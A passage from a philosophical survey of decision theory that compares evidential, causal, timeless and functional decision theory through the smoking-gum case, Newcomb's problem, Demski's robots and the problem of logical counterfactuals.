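where both sides use ordinary conditional probabilities. If a decision to chew is as good a sign of the gene as the craving was, the figures in the last table apply again. Supposing that she has decided to chew, the agent faces an 85% risk if she goes through with it and 95% if she doesn't, so chewing is ratifiable. Supposing that she has decided to abstain, her risk is 15% if she abstains and 12% if she chews after all, so abstaining is not.

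Jeffrey applied the test to a prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners get four years if they confess and one year if they stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each expects the other to decide as he does, so plain EDT favours silence, with an expected sentence of about one year rather than about four. But once a prisoner supposes that he has decided to stay silent, he thinks his partner has almost certainly decided the same, and confessing would set him free. Silence is therefore not ratifiable, and only confession is. Jeffrey thus reached the causal theorist's answer by adding only the distinction between deciding and doing to EDT.

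### Slips and popcorn

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an example that undermines the third premise. Each prisoner thinks he might decide one thing and do the other, and that whatever causes this slip will probably cause his partner to make the same one. If a prisoner has decided to confess but stays silent, the same influence has probably silenced his partner, so they probably get a year each. If he does confess, they probably get four years each. In this example, silence is ratifiable and confession is not. Jeffrey still thought confession was right, and by 1983 he had given up ratifiability as a general answer.

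Eells's version fails at the same point, because even complete knowledge of one's beliefs and desires doesn't reveal a slip that they don't produce. Eells and Elliott Sober reply that someone who expects such slips should doubt that decision theory applies to his situation, and that the doubt should grow with the bias of the slips. Armendt answers that a biased slip can be far from inevitable, and that a person who will probably do what he decides still has a decision to make. Armendt's answer seems right, although the example is strained. Sobel points out that a stroke could stop a prisoner from carrying out his decision, but that nobody would expect his partner to have one at the same moment.

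Sobel's own counterexample does not depend on matching accidents. A woman in a cinema would love popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal advertisement exactly when there is popcorn left, and that she will go to the lobby if and only if the advertisement works on her. Say that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. She gives popcorn a 2% chance overall, but 99% given that she goes and 1% given that she stays.

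| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 9.8 | −9.6 |
| Stay | −0.02 | −0.04 |

She should stay in her seat, and deliberating in Eells's way makes things worse. As she leans towards going, she grows more confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the time her act no longer carries information about popcorn, she is almost certain that there is some. In the gum case, the agent's final credence in the gene did not matter, because chewing is better whatever that credence is. Neither act is dominant in the popcorn case, so it is not enough for the correlation to disappear. Sobel suspects that nobody would have tried the tickle defence if the early examples had been like this one.

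In the popcorn case, though, the stipulated correlation is hard to hold fixed, because the woman is supposed to be a committed follower of EDT who always acts on the calculation that uses it. If her calculation would send her to the lobby whether or not the advertisement flashed, then going is no sign of popcorn, and she should stay. But if she would stay unless the advertisement moved her, going becomes a sign of popcorn again.

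### Robots that do not know what they like

David Lewis attacked the second premise. He granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted a theory that could also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that every decision theory idealises. Causal decision theory requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses, which is also more than most people can manage. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and treat people's ability to follow them as a separate matter.

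Abram Demski's stronger version of the smoking case relies on this kind of ignorance. A factory makes two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this, but none knows its own type. The part of a robot that forms beliefs has no access to the robot's utilities or to the part that uses them to choose acts, so the robot has no tickle to notice.

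Suppose every robot also smokes by accident 1% of the time. If the smoke-lovers smoked at every opportunity, smoking would almost prove that a robot was on the list. Smoking would then be worth 10 − 99 = −89, against about −1 for abstaining, so they would stop. If they smoked only by accident, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list. It would then be worth 10 − 50 = −40, against −50 for abstaining, so they would start again. Evidential smoke-lovers therefore settle at a smoking rate of about 1.5%, where smoking raises a robot's chance of being on the list to about 60% and both acts are worth about −50. They give up almost all of their smoking, and the hunter kills them anyway. Causal smoke-lovers simply smoke. Letting an evidential robot choose its policy before it observes anything doesn't help either, because it has no observation to set aside.

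Ignorance of this kind can also make CDT look bad. Suppose everyone in a kingdom is either good or evil and can't tell which. A magic sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at 10 and evil people at nothing, but it gives an evil person an itch for life, which everyone values at −100. An evil person never has a reason to pick it up. A good evidential agent can infer that if she takes the sword, she must be good, so she takes it and gains 10. A good causal agent who thinks the odds are even calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and leaves it alone. Defenders of CDT find her caution sensible, since she has no independent idea whether she is good. But the evidential agents do better, because only the good ones take the sword.

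Demski concedes that his robots are badly designed, though he thinks people are partly like them when it comes to their own values. A real person would probably feel a glow at the thought of heroic deeds, or an urge for a cigarette, and could take that into account. But the example still shows a disadvantage of EDT. An evidential agent has to know everything that goes into her choice to discount misleading correlations, while a causal agent can ignore them without knowing what produced them.

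### Whose statistics?

Even an agent who feels no craving can question whether the survey applies to her. People who throw away expensive things are richer than average, but she should not throw away her jewellery in the hope of finding that she is rich. She would be acting on an argument about statistics, and rich people throw things away for other reasons. To infer her own wealth from the correlation, she would have to treat herself as a random member of a group that she joined for an unusual reason.

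The gum survey has the same problem. If the critics are right, evidential agents who have read it and don't know whether they carry the gene all refuse gum. In a population made up entirely of such agents, the gene would make no difference to who chews, so chewing would be no evidence of the gene. The correlation has to come from people who decide in some other way.

A critic therefore has to explain how the gene causes people to chew gum. If it changes what they want, an agent who knows she would enjoy some gum already has most of the evidence that chewing it could give her about whether she has the gene. If it changes how they decide, the carriers who chew because of it are not following EDT, so data about them are a poor guide to someone who is.

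Conditioning on all the available evidence is a good reply to the objection from bare statistics, but it leaves open which statistics an agent should use instead. Suppose that doctors give strong HIV drugs mainly to their sickest patients, so treated patients die more often. A doctor who concluded that the drugs were killing people would be making the naive mistake. An evidential theorist would tell him to condition on everything he knows about his patient, including his own reasons for prescribing. But he may not know how sick the patient is, and statisticians can estimate a drug's effect even when severity wasn't recorded. Those estimates have an obvious use in CDT. In EDT, the advice to use all the evidence is correct in principle but gives the doctor little practical help.

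Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that sophisticated versions of EDT imitate CDT, because they get the right answers by conditioning on whatever variables confound the relation between act and outcome. His examples are the tickle and the ratifiable decision. The criticism is fair if the agent uses a causal graph to decide what to condition on. But she can condition on the craving because she knows about it. She doesn't know whether she has the gene, however, and if she averages over that uncertainty using the population's 50%, whichever act she is considering, she is doing the causal calculation.

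Vassend also gives an example with no hidden common cause. Someone's computer works well apart from an occasional freeze, and she knows nothing about repairs. It seems obvious that leaving it alone won't change its chance of working and that tinkering will lower it. EDT cannot represent both thoughts. If the computer has a 90% chance of working when she leaves it alone and 40% when she tinkers, and she is 20% likely to tinker, its overall chance is 80%, so leaving it alone raises the chance by ten points rather than leaving it unchanged. This doesn't affect her choice, because 90% is still more than 40%. Vassend replies that a theory should also capture the reasons behind a choice, and that people often have to reason without exact figures. But an evidential agent can also reason without exact figures, by comparing the two acts with each other and ignoring the overall chance.

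### Causes as patterns of independence

Some evidential theorists are happy to use causal graphs, because they think that a graph only summarises which things are independent of which, given others. Suppose an agent's beliefs fit a graph that includes her own process of deciding. Let X be her choice and Z everything that feeds into it. If she knows Z, her choice can't tell her anything more about its own causes, and

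P(outcome | X, Z) = P(outcome | do(X), Z).

Conditioning and intervening then give the same result. On this view, the naive agent in the gum case went wrong by leaving out part of Z, and causal language is a convenient way to track what a fully informed evidential agent would ignore.

One objection is that different causal stories can fit the same probabilities. The correlation between rain and wet pavements, for example, doesn't show which causes the other. The evidential theorist answers by adding the agent's own choices to the graph. If wet pavements caused rain, the agent's decision to pour water on a pavement would be correlated with rain. It isn't, so she can rule out that story from probabilities alone.

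Critics also say that an agent who knows which facts feed into her choice already has causal knowledge. That objection seems weak, since an agent can hardly apply any decision rule without having its inputs. Missing inputs are a more serious problem. If part of Z is hidden from her, as the robots' tastes are from them, she can't condition on its actual value, and the equation no longer helps. The equation also requires her to have some chance of performing every act, which a small chance of acting at random, like the robots' 1%, would ensure.

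### Does self-knowledge also settle what is in the box?

If an agent's knowledge of her own desires screens off the gene, it may also screen off the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If she knows her own state of mind as well as the predictor did, taking one box gives her no new evidence about the contents, and she should take both boxes. Evidential theorists who wanted to chew gum and collect the million seem to have to give up one. They could use the tickle defence in only one of the problems, but as Yudkowsky says, they would need to explain why.

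Eells accepted the consequence. He held that a sophisticated evidential agent takes both boxes, and since most decision theorists at the time thought this was the rational choice, it counted in his favour. Whether deliberation really leads there is less clear. Let d be the difference between the probability that the box is full given one-boxing and the probability that it is full given two-boxing. The evidential advantage of taking one box is

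$1,000,000 × d − $1,000,

so one-boxing is better whenever d is above 0.001. Huttegger starts with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, which makes d equal to 0.8. Self-knowledge has to bring that down almost to nothing before an evidential agent changes her mind.

In Brian Skyrms's model of this process, the agent becomes more confident of taking whichever option currently has the higher evidential expected utility. If d stays fixed, she becomes certain of taking one box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms let d depend on how undecided she is, with d large when she is torn and shrinking to zero as she approaches certainty either way. An agent who starts out torn moves towards one-boxing until d falls to 0.001, where the two options tie. If she became any more confident, two-boxing would have the higher expected utility and her confidence in one-boxing would fall again. She therefore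 stays nearly sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out close to certain of two-boxing ends up two-boxing.

Eells answered that the agent also feels some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT that isn't in the agent's beliefs or preferences about the problem, and he changes a different part of the model. He sees no reason for her to stop thinking because two options tie, as long as her act still carries information that further reflection might uncover. In his version, d keeps shrinking while she reflects. She may lean towards one box at first, but once d falls below 0.001 she starts to lean towards both, and she always ends up certain that she will take both.

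This reconciles EDT with CDT in Newcomb's problem if reflection eliminates the correlation, but Huttegger doesn't claim that it always does. His result covers an agent who acts with what he calls *integrity*, meaning that her choice rests only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she endorses. If she believes that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection, d may stay well above zero and she may take one box. Huttegger considers this position uncomfortable, because she must think that hidden factors influence her choice. But a one-boxer can reply that this is a natural way to read the puzzle, which stipulates an excellent predictor and doesn't imply that the predictor's advantage disappears once the agent has thought hard enough.

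Imperfect self-knowledge matters less in the gum case. Suppose that, given all she knows about herself, an agent's chance of having the gene is 50% if she abstains. Chewing is still better for her unless her chance if she chews is above 58%. So if reflection left a difference of one percentage point between the probabilities conditional on each act in both problems, she would chew the gum and take one box, as Yudkowsky would like. Unfortunately, she would do so only because of the stakes. With $20,000 in the transparent box instead of $1,000, she would take both boxes.

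Frank Ramsey's view of agency leads to two-boxing more directly. He held that a person's present choice is irrelevant, from her own point of view, to any past event, although it may be a sign of the past to other people or to herself later on. If he was right, no evidential agent may treat her present choice as evidence about what a predictor did yesterday, however much the predictor knew. Ramsey's view settles the dilemma by forbidding the inference that one-boxers rely on, so they have little reason to accept it. Sobel lists "Just one box for me, thank you" as the response of one-boxers who have never felt the need for a theory here.

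A more recent answer is that an agent can know all her beliefs and desires and still be unsure what her deliberation will conclude, just as someone can know how a calculator works without knowing what answer it will give. The online discussion *Is EDT correct?* asks whether EDT still makes any mistakes given the tickle defence, and whether it then differs from a "logical" version that accounts for this uncertainty.

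## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is based on the similarity between an agent who doesn't yet know what she will decide and an observer who hasn't worked out what the two calculators will show. The agent chooses the output of her own computation that would be best, taking into account every place where that output makes a difference. Yudkowsky sketched the theory online in 2009, in posts such as *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and published his monograph on it in 2010.

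### The procedure

In this theory, a computation is an algorithm with every input filled in. The output of the algorithm "multiply by 987" depends on the number someone puts in, but the computation 678 × 987 has the same output wherever anyone works it out. An agent's decision is a computation in this sense if it consists of her way of choosing, applied to her particular beliefs, desires and circumstances.

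The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. She draws a causal graph of her situation and adds a node for each relevant computation whose output she doesn't know. One of these nodes stands for her own decision. It has arrows to her physical act and to anything else that depends on the same output, such as a simulation of her.
2. She conditions on what she knows about the starting state of her decision process, including her beliefs and desires.
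3. For each output she could give, she sets her computation node to that output, deletes any arrows into the node, and recomputes everything that depends on it. She leaves everything else alone.
4. She calculates the expected utility of each output and returns the best one.

Write C for the node and s for the known starting state. The three rules are then:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

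CDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

TDT: choose the output a with the highest Σ P(o | do(C = a), s) × U(o)

This formula restates Yudkowsky's in the notation used for the other two. His own version uses the probability of a conditional, "if this computation were to yield a, then o would result", much as Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT uses "if I were to do A". The three formulas must agree whenever the act is correlated only with its effects and the computation that produces it, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out for the successor theory.

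Conditioning on the starting state plays the same role as the tickle defence. An agent who wants gum takes that desire into account before she evaluates any output, so if the desire is evidence of the gene, she has already counted that evidence.

Deleting the arrows comes from CDT, and *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, gives a reason for it that doesn't involve predictors. In an example from Gary Drescher, an agent has several numbered options, each worth its own number, and knows that she always takes the best one. She calculates that option 7 is worth 7. She then reasons that if she took option 6, it would have to be worth at least 7, since she would never take anything worse, but it is actually worth 6. Her mistake is to reason backward from an output to the calculation behind it, which cutting the node off from its causes prevents.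 Yudkowsky suspects that any agent who considers her own decision needs something like this cut, because otherwise she would have to finish the calculation in order to carry it out.

Everything downstream of the node changes with it, even things the agent has already observed. Suppose a driver rescues the agent from a desert only because he predicts that she will pay him $100 once they reach the city. Once she is safe, she still concludes that he would have left her behind if her output had been "don't pay", so she pays.

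### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

In Yudkowsky's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer and whom the experimenters copy. Andy's state at 7:00 and the computation node each have one arrow to the simulated Andy's choice and another to the real Andy's choice at 8:00. The simulated choice determines what goes into box B.

Knowing Andy's state at 7:00 does not make the two choices independent, because the node still connects them. If Andy sets the node to "one box", both Andys take one box, box B is full, and he leaves with $1,000,000. If he sets it to "two boxes", both take two, box B is empty, and he leaves with $1,000. He therefore returns "one box". Under CDT, he would instead set his own physical act, which lies below the node, so the simulated choice and the contents of box B would not change.

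TDT therefore takes its method from CDT but shares EDT's verdict here because of where it cuts the causal graph. It also avoids a difficulty for evidential agents. Skyrms's deliberating agent lost her evidence about the box as she became sure of taking it alone, and she began to have doubts. A timeless agent can be nearly certain that she will take one box, and that it is full, without being tempted by the other $1,000. She estimates what would follow from the output "two boxes" by setting the node to that value, so her estimate does not depend on how likely she thinks that output is.

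Real predictors would rarely run an exact copy, but they might not need to. The young Gauss is said to have added up the numbers from 1 to 100 at once, without doing the ninety-nine additions his teacher expected, and a predictor might likewise find a short cut to Andy's decision. Or it might simulate him in a million rooms with walls of every colour except the green of the real one. If 999 in every thousand simulated Andys take one box, it can predict with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will too. This works as long as Andy doesn't know that green is special, since he then has no reason to let the wall colour influence him.

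If the shortcut provably gives Andy's answer, one node can stand for both computations. If it is only likely to give his answer, Yudkowsky suggests either an arrow from Andy's node to the prediction that allows for some chance of error, or an extra variable that represents which computation the predictor is running. He calls the arrow "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks causal graphs are not really suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

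The extra variable makes for an easy calculation. Suppose that the predictor runs the agent's computation with probability q and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If her output is "one box", box B is full with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. If it is "two boxes", the box is full only if the predictor tossed the coin and it happened to favour her, which has probability (1 − q)/2. So:

One box: $1,000,000 × (1 + q)/2

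Two boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − q)/2 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000,000 × q − $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever q is above 0.001, or 0.1%.

| Chance that the predictor runs her computation | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 98% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the last row the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the figures match those an evidential agent gets at that accuracy. The thresholds also match, since when q is 0.1% the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, the accuracy at which an evidential agent becomes indifferent.

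The match depends on where the predictor's accuracy comes from. An evidential agent needs to know only how often the predictor is right about people like her, while a timeless agent needs to know whether the prediction would have been different if her computation had given a different output. If the predictor goes by people's home towns and would have made the same prediction whatever the timeless agent's output, then q is zero and she takes both boxes, however good the predictor's record is.

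### The gum case

The gum case does not obviously need a computation node, because no one in it simulates or predicts anybody. Yudkowsky finds a use for one by asking how the correlation between chewing gum and having the gene could last, given that it would disappear if everyone who read the research decided to chew.

He therefore imagines a world where most people are evidential agents by instinct and don't take their cravings into account. They see that chewers die young, so they abstain. Abstaining does the most harm to people with the gene, who need gum the most, and in time a mutation changes how carriers, and only carriers, make decisions. Carriers now carry out computation X, whose output is "chew", while people without the gene carry out computation E, whose output is "abstain".

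In the graph, the gene has arrows to throat abscesses and to whether a person chews. Both computations also have arrows to whether she chews, but only E matters if she lacks the gene, and only X matters if she has it. The gene has no arrow to E or X because it affects which calculation goes on in someone's head but can't affect the result of that calculation, just as a factory in Taiwan can't affect the product of 678 and 987.

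Louie has the gene, and he agrees with any onlooker that his chewing is a sign that he has it. But when he considers abstaining, he asks what would happen if X had the output "abstain". Everyone would then abstain, with or without the gene, so abstaining would not be a sign of whether someone has it. His risk of dying from an abscess would rise from 89% to 99%, so he chews.

The answer is the same if Louie doesn't know which computation he carries out. Suppose he thinks the odds are even. If X yields "chew", his risk is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%. If it yields "abstain", his risk is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%. His chance of having the gene is 50% in both calculations, because the gene doesn't depend on X.

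Yudkowsky is not entirely consistent about agents who are ignorant of themselves. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he writes that an agent who can't observe her own utility function falls outside the theory as he formulated it, whereas the monograph allows for Louie's uncertainty by treating the gene as a switch between E and X. The monograph's treatment seems better. Self-knowledge matters less to a timeless agent than to an evidential one because she never infers the gene from her output. But she still has to decide which node is hers, which may be hard if she knows very little about how she thinks.

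The rules now compare as follows, with EDT in the naive form that uses only the survey:

| | What the agent supposes to be different | Newcomb's problem | Gum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her act and whatever it is evidence for | One box | Abstain |
| CDT | Her act and its effects | Two boxes | Chew |
| TDT | The output of her computation and whatever depends on it | One box | Chew |

Many people would like a theory that gives the verdicts in the last row, which is a reason to check that Yudkowsky has not simply built them in. TDT gives different answers in the two problems because the graph for Newcomb's problem has a path from the computation to the contents of the box, while the graph for the gum case has no such path to the gene. Drescher, who otherwise admired the theory, wondered whether Yudkowsky could be accused of assuming his favoured answer by deciding that the other instances of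 a computation change along with the agent's own.

Yudkowsky replies with the two-calculators argument. An agent who has inspected her own code and the predictor's may still expect her choice to match the prediction, so her graph needs a node for the output she hasn't worked out yet.

That is a good reason to draw the node, but a causal agent can draw it too and still cut the arrow into her own act. To argue that she should cut at the node instead, Yudkowsky needs to show that something is wrong with what she imagines when she cuts at her act.

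### Worlds that the agent could know to be impossible

Yudkowsky thinks the causal agent and the naive evidential agent both err by imagining a world they could know to be impossible.

His causal agent, Bob, has watched the predictor play a thousand games and predict correctly every time. When the next player takes only box B, Bob expects it to contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he reasons that the predictor has already left his box B empty because it knows he is a causal theorist, so he would get nothing by taking that box alone. He is treating himself as a special case by abandoning the graph that worked for everyone else. If the predictor works by simulation, he is also imagining that the same computation outputs "two boxes" in the simulation and "one box" in his own head, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 has different answers in different places.

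The evidential agent who gives up gum has a similar problem if he is a carrier like Louie. He thinks that if he abstained, he would probably turn out to lack the gene. For abstaining to be such good news, the other carriers must go on chewing, so X would have one output in his case and a different one in all of theirs.

Yudkowsky admits that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds too. Her computation has only one output, so every alternative she considers, except the one she ends up choosing, is impossible. The difference is that she doesn't yet know which alternatives are impossible. He compares this to reasoning about Fermat's Last Theorem. Before anyone had proved it, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false, although it was true all along. Now that there is a proof, anyone who supposes the theorem false can quickly derive a contradiction. Bob's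 world is like the second case, because he can already see the contradiction.

Bob can reply, however, that he is imagining his computation with only one output, "two boxes", while his hand does something else on this occasion, perhaps because of a stray cosmic ray. Deleting the arrow into his act represents more or less this scenario, which is not contradictory. It is very unlikely, but Lewis's account of "if I were to" always involved a small miracle. So Yudkowsky has not shown that the causal agent's world is impossible. He has a better case that it is the wrong world to consider, because someone deciding what to do wants to know what would follow if she decided differently, and she can't learn that by imagining that her hand fails to carry out her decision.

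The charge against EDT applies only to an agent who takes the survey at face value. An agent who understood that all carriers run the same computation would treat her own abstaining as evidence that the other carriers abstain too, and the inconsistency would disappear.

A timeless agent also may not be able to stay ignorant of her own decision for long. If she has faced Newcomb's problem many times, she knows that she takes one box, and two-boxing then looks as impossible to her as Bob's world should look to Bob. Yudkowsky answers that she doesn't know her decision as a logical fact, as long as she allows some chance, however small, that further thought would change it. That keeps her alternatives open, but it makes the difference between her and Bob depend on that small doubt. An evidential agent relies on something similar, since she can't condition on an act to which she assigns zero probability.

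Some readers will object that it makes no sense to "set" an output that is already fixed. In 1974, Martin Gardner described a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B contains a large number. The agent gets the million if the number is prime, and the predictor has picked a prime only if it expects her to take that box alone. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change her own decision either, if that means giving it first one value and then another. He proposes saying that decisions determine the future rather than change it. An egg can be whole at seven and broken at eight, but the future is never first one way and then another. On this view, an agent in a deterministic world still determines what happens, because the outcome depends partly on her deliberation. She also determines a prediction that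 depends on the result of her deliberation, even if the predictor made it yesterday, and this is the sense in which the theory is "timeless".

### Trying the other act

Yudkowsky also argues that only a timeless agent can check her predictions by acting differently once and seeing what happens.

To test this on an evidential agent, he makes the abscesses uncomfortable but not fatal, with a fresh chance of one each day. The agent lacks the gene and abstains from chewing. She correctly expects few abscesses, but she also expects that if she chewed, she would have as many as other chewers, most of whom carry the gene. If someone persuaded her to chew for a few months, she would find that her rate stayed low, contrary to her prediction.

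Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal agent who has no idea what he is going to do may think there is a 63% chance that taking both boxes will bring him $1,001,000. But he is about to take both boxes, so box B is empty and he is wrong about what that act will bring him. This mistake could cost him money if there is a third button that takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that returns $500 if box B is full. At 63%, the bet looks worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses that button and loses $100.

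He can avoid this by working out in advance that he will take both boxes, and he then correctly expects $1,000. But he also expects nothing from taking one box. If he takes one box out of curiosity, the predictor will have foreseen it and he will find $1,000,000. To predict that result, he must revise his forecast as soon as he plans to take one box, and expect $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from two. Yudkowsky objects that we don't let physicists switch to a rival's predictions whenever someone proposes an unusual experiment. A timeless agent expects $1,000 from two boxes and $1,000,000 from one throughout, and she gets the amount she expects whichever she tries.

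This identifies a real advantage, although EDT shares it in Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent's forecasts for both acts would also come true. But causal theorists would propose a different experiment. Yudkowsky has one of them suggest that an outside force, unknown to the predictor, should press the button. If it pressed "one box" for the causal agent, he would get nothing, as he expected, while the timeless agent would get $1,001,000 if it pressed "two boxes" for her, more than she would have got otherwise.

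By ordinary scientific standards, that is the better-designed experiment. Yudkowsky explains elsewhere in the monograph that medical researchers toss coins to decide which patients get a drug because people's decisions, unlike coin tosses, tend to be correlated with many background conditions. Letting the agent decide for herself to try one box is like letting doctors choose which patients get the drug, because the prediction varies along with the decision. A defender of TDT can answer that the agent is wondering what would happen if she chose to press the button, not what would happen if a coin or a stranger pressed it for her. But the two sides disagree about whether she should be asking that question, so neither experiment can settle the matter.

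Yudkowsky more or less concedes this. He calls all three theories, including TDT, unfalsifiable because an agent can only test her prediction for the act she performs on that occasion, while the theories differ over the acts she didn't perform. He concludes that since nobody can observe what would have happened, agents may as well imagine it in the way that leaves them best off. This practical argument seems stronger than the appeal to testability, but it brings back the question of whether ending up rich in Newcomb's problem shows that someone chose well.

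### From timeless to functional decision theory

TDT has limits even on those practical terms. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claimed that TDT handles 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, and that an agent able to rewrite her own code would have no reason to abandon it as long as her payoff depended on what she decided and not on the algorithm she used. A commenter replied with a case in which she would do better with a different decision algorithm.

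A person submits a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The other programs in the pool all follow TDT. They have access to the submitted program's code, but each assigns equal probability to facing that program or another TDT program.

Suppose the person submits a causal program, which is certain to defect. A timeless program that cooperates has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, its timeless opponents will defect too, so its expected payoff is only 1. The timeless program therefore cooperates, and the causal program gets 6 against it. A timeless program would have got only 5 in the causal program's place. So a timeless agent who wants the most for herself should submit a causal program.

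Yudkowsky answered that the case falls outside the class he had in mind, because the other programs respond to how the submitted program decides as well as to what it does. He added that the other programs might do better to defect against any causal program, so that nobody would want to submit one. That would turn the case into a contest over who commits first, which he listed as an open problem. His defence is partly fair, but he designed the theory for agents like these, who can read each other's code.

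The 2010 monograph also lacks a finished algorithm. Yudkowsky put off the formal statement because he wanted to add some steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability, and what he presents there is the core of the procedure without them. Yudkowsky and Soares supplied a formal rule in 2017 under the name of functional decision theory (FDT), and they list the 2010 paper among several forerunners of it. With V for utility, P for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed, the rule is:

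FDT: choose the a with the highest expected value of V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)

The node's exact label is now the output of this very rule when applied to these probabilities, this graph and these observations. The label is circular, since the agent's model contains a variable whose name refers to the model. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this circularity is harmless, because the agent needs to refer to the output but doesn't need to know what it is. A standard theorem about self-reference in programs guarantees that she can build such a model. They also drop the extra steps and say that FDT needs no test of ratifiability.

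The larger change concerns observations. A timeless agent recomputes whatever depends on her output but takes the rest of what she has seen as given. Under FDT, observations enter only as inputs to the function. An agent who sees y instead of x sets a different node, the one for the function's output on y, rather than conditioning on y. The two theories can therefore disagree when a predictor's behaviour depends both on the agent's output and on something she has already observed, such as the result of a coin toss. A timeless agent ignores the branch in which the coin fell differently, while a functional agent still gives it weight. This brings FDT close to the *updateless* theories of Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, in which an agent follows the policy (an act for each possible observation) that looked best before she observed anything. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer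 a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, though this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

Later work has also used a variable for what produces the act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents Newcomb's problem in two layers, one for ordinary variables such as the act and the prediction, and another for the mechanisms that produce them, including the agent's decision rule. A decision rule is not quite the same as the output of a computation, but the extra layer lets us distinguish intervening on what the agent does from intervening on how she decides.

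In Newcomb's problem and the gum case, FDT gives the same verdicts as TDT for the same reasons. Both theories need a graph that already shows which facts would be different if the computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is given this graph, just as a causal agent is given her causal graph, and they describe working it out from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

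## What it means for a fact to depend on a computation's output

To draw the graph that timeless and functional decision theory need, one has to settle the relevant *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would be true if a computation had a different output. Since a deterministic computation has only one output, these claims suppose something impossible. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that having the agent sometimes decide by tossing a coin doesn't help, because "toss a coin" is then her decision function's only output.

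Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), call the relation that FDT relies on *subjunctive dependence*. Two devices that compute the same function have the same output for logical reasons, and they would still match if that output were different. So if we suppose that one device's output is different, we should suppose the same about its exact copies, but there is no agreed account of what to suppose about everything else.

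### Supposing a falsehood

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that 678 × 987 is 669168, when it is really 669186. Subtracting one number from the other gives 18 = 0, dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0. An agent who reasoned like this about her own output could prove both that an act pays a million dollars and that it pays nothing.

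Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians often suppose falsehoods, but do so to derive a contradiction and then reject the supposition. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, anything at all follows from the false supposition that FDT recommends taking both boxes. For example, box B would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars.

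Still, people seem to reason sensibly about some impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from cryptography in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Most mathematicians believe, but can't prove, that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and that description would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP.

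When we suppose that a mathematical truth is false, it is hard to say which consequences to draw and which to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares use the sum 6288 + 1048 = 7336 as an example, and *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, lists several incompatible ways to suppose it false. If we keep the usual rules of arithmetic, we can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 does not equal itself, and soon that no number does. Or we could suppose that addition follows a different rule for some numbers. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) thinks that physics depends so heavily on mathematics that a world where the sum was false would have no atoms or electrons. Imagining such a world is little help to someone trying to work out what is in a box.

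Schwarz also asks what happens to the agent's other beliefs when she supposes a false output. She presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so her revised probabilities break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. And if FDT actually yields one act in this problem and a different act in another problem, it is unclear whether the second fact stays fixed when she supposes the first is false. If it doesn't, she might choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

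He wonders why the agent can't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here". Such agents could exist, so the supposition leads to no contradiction. It would work for a predictor who had examined her, because the predictor would have found a different kind of agent. But it would not change the output of a distant machine that carried out the same computation and had no connection with her. Yudkowsky added a computation node because of cases like that.

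### Arrows between computations

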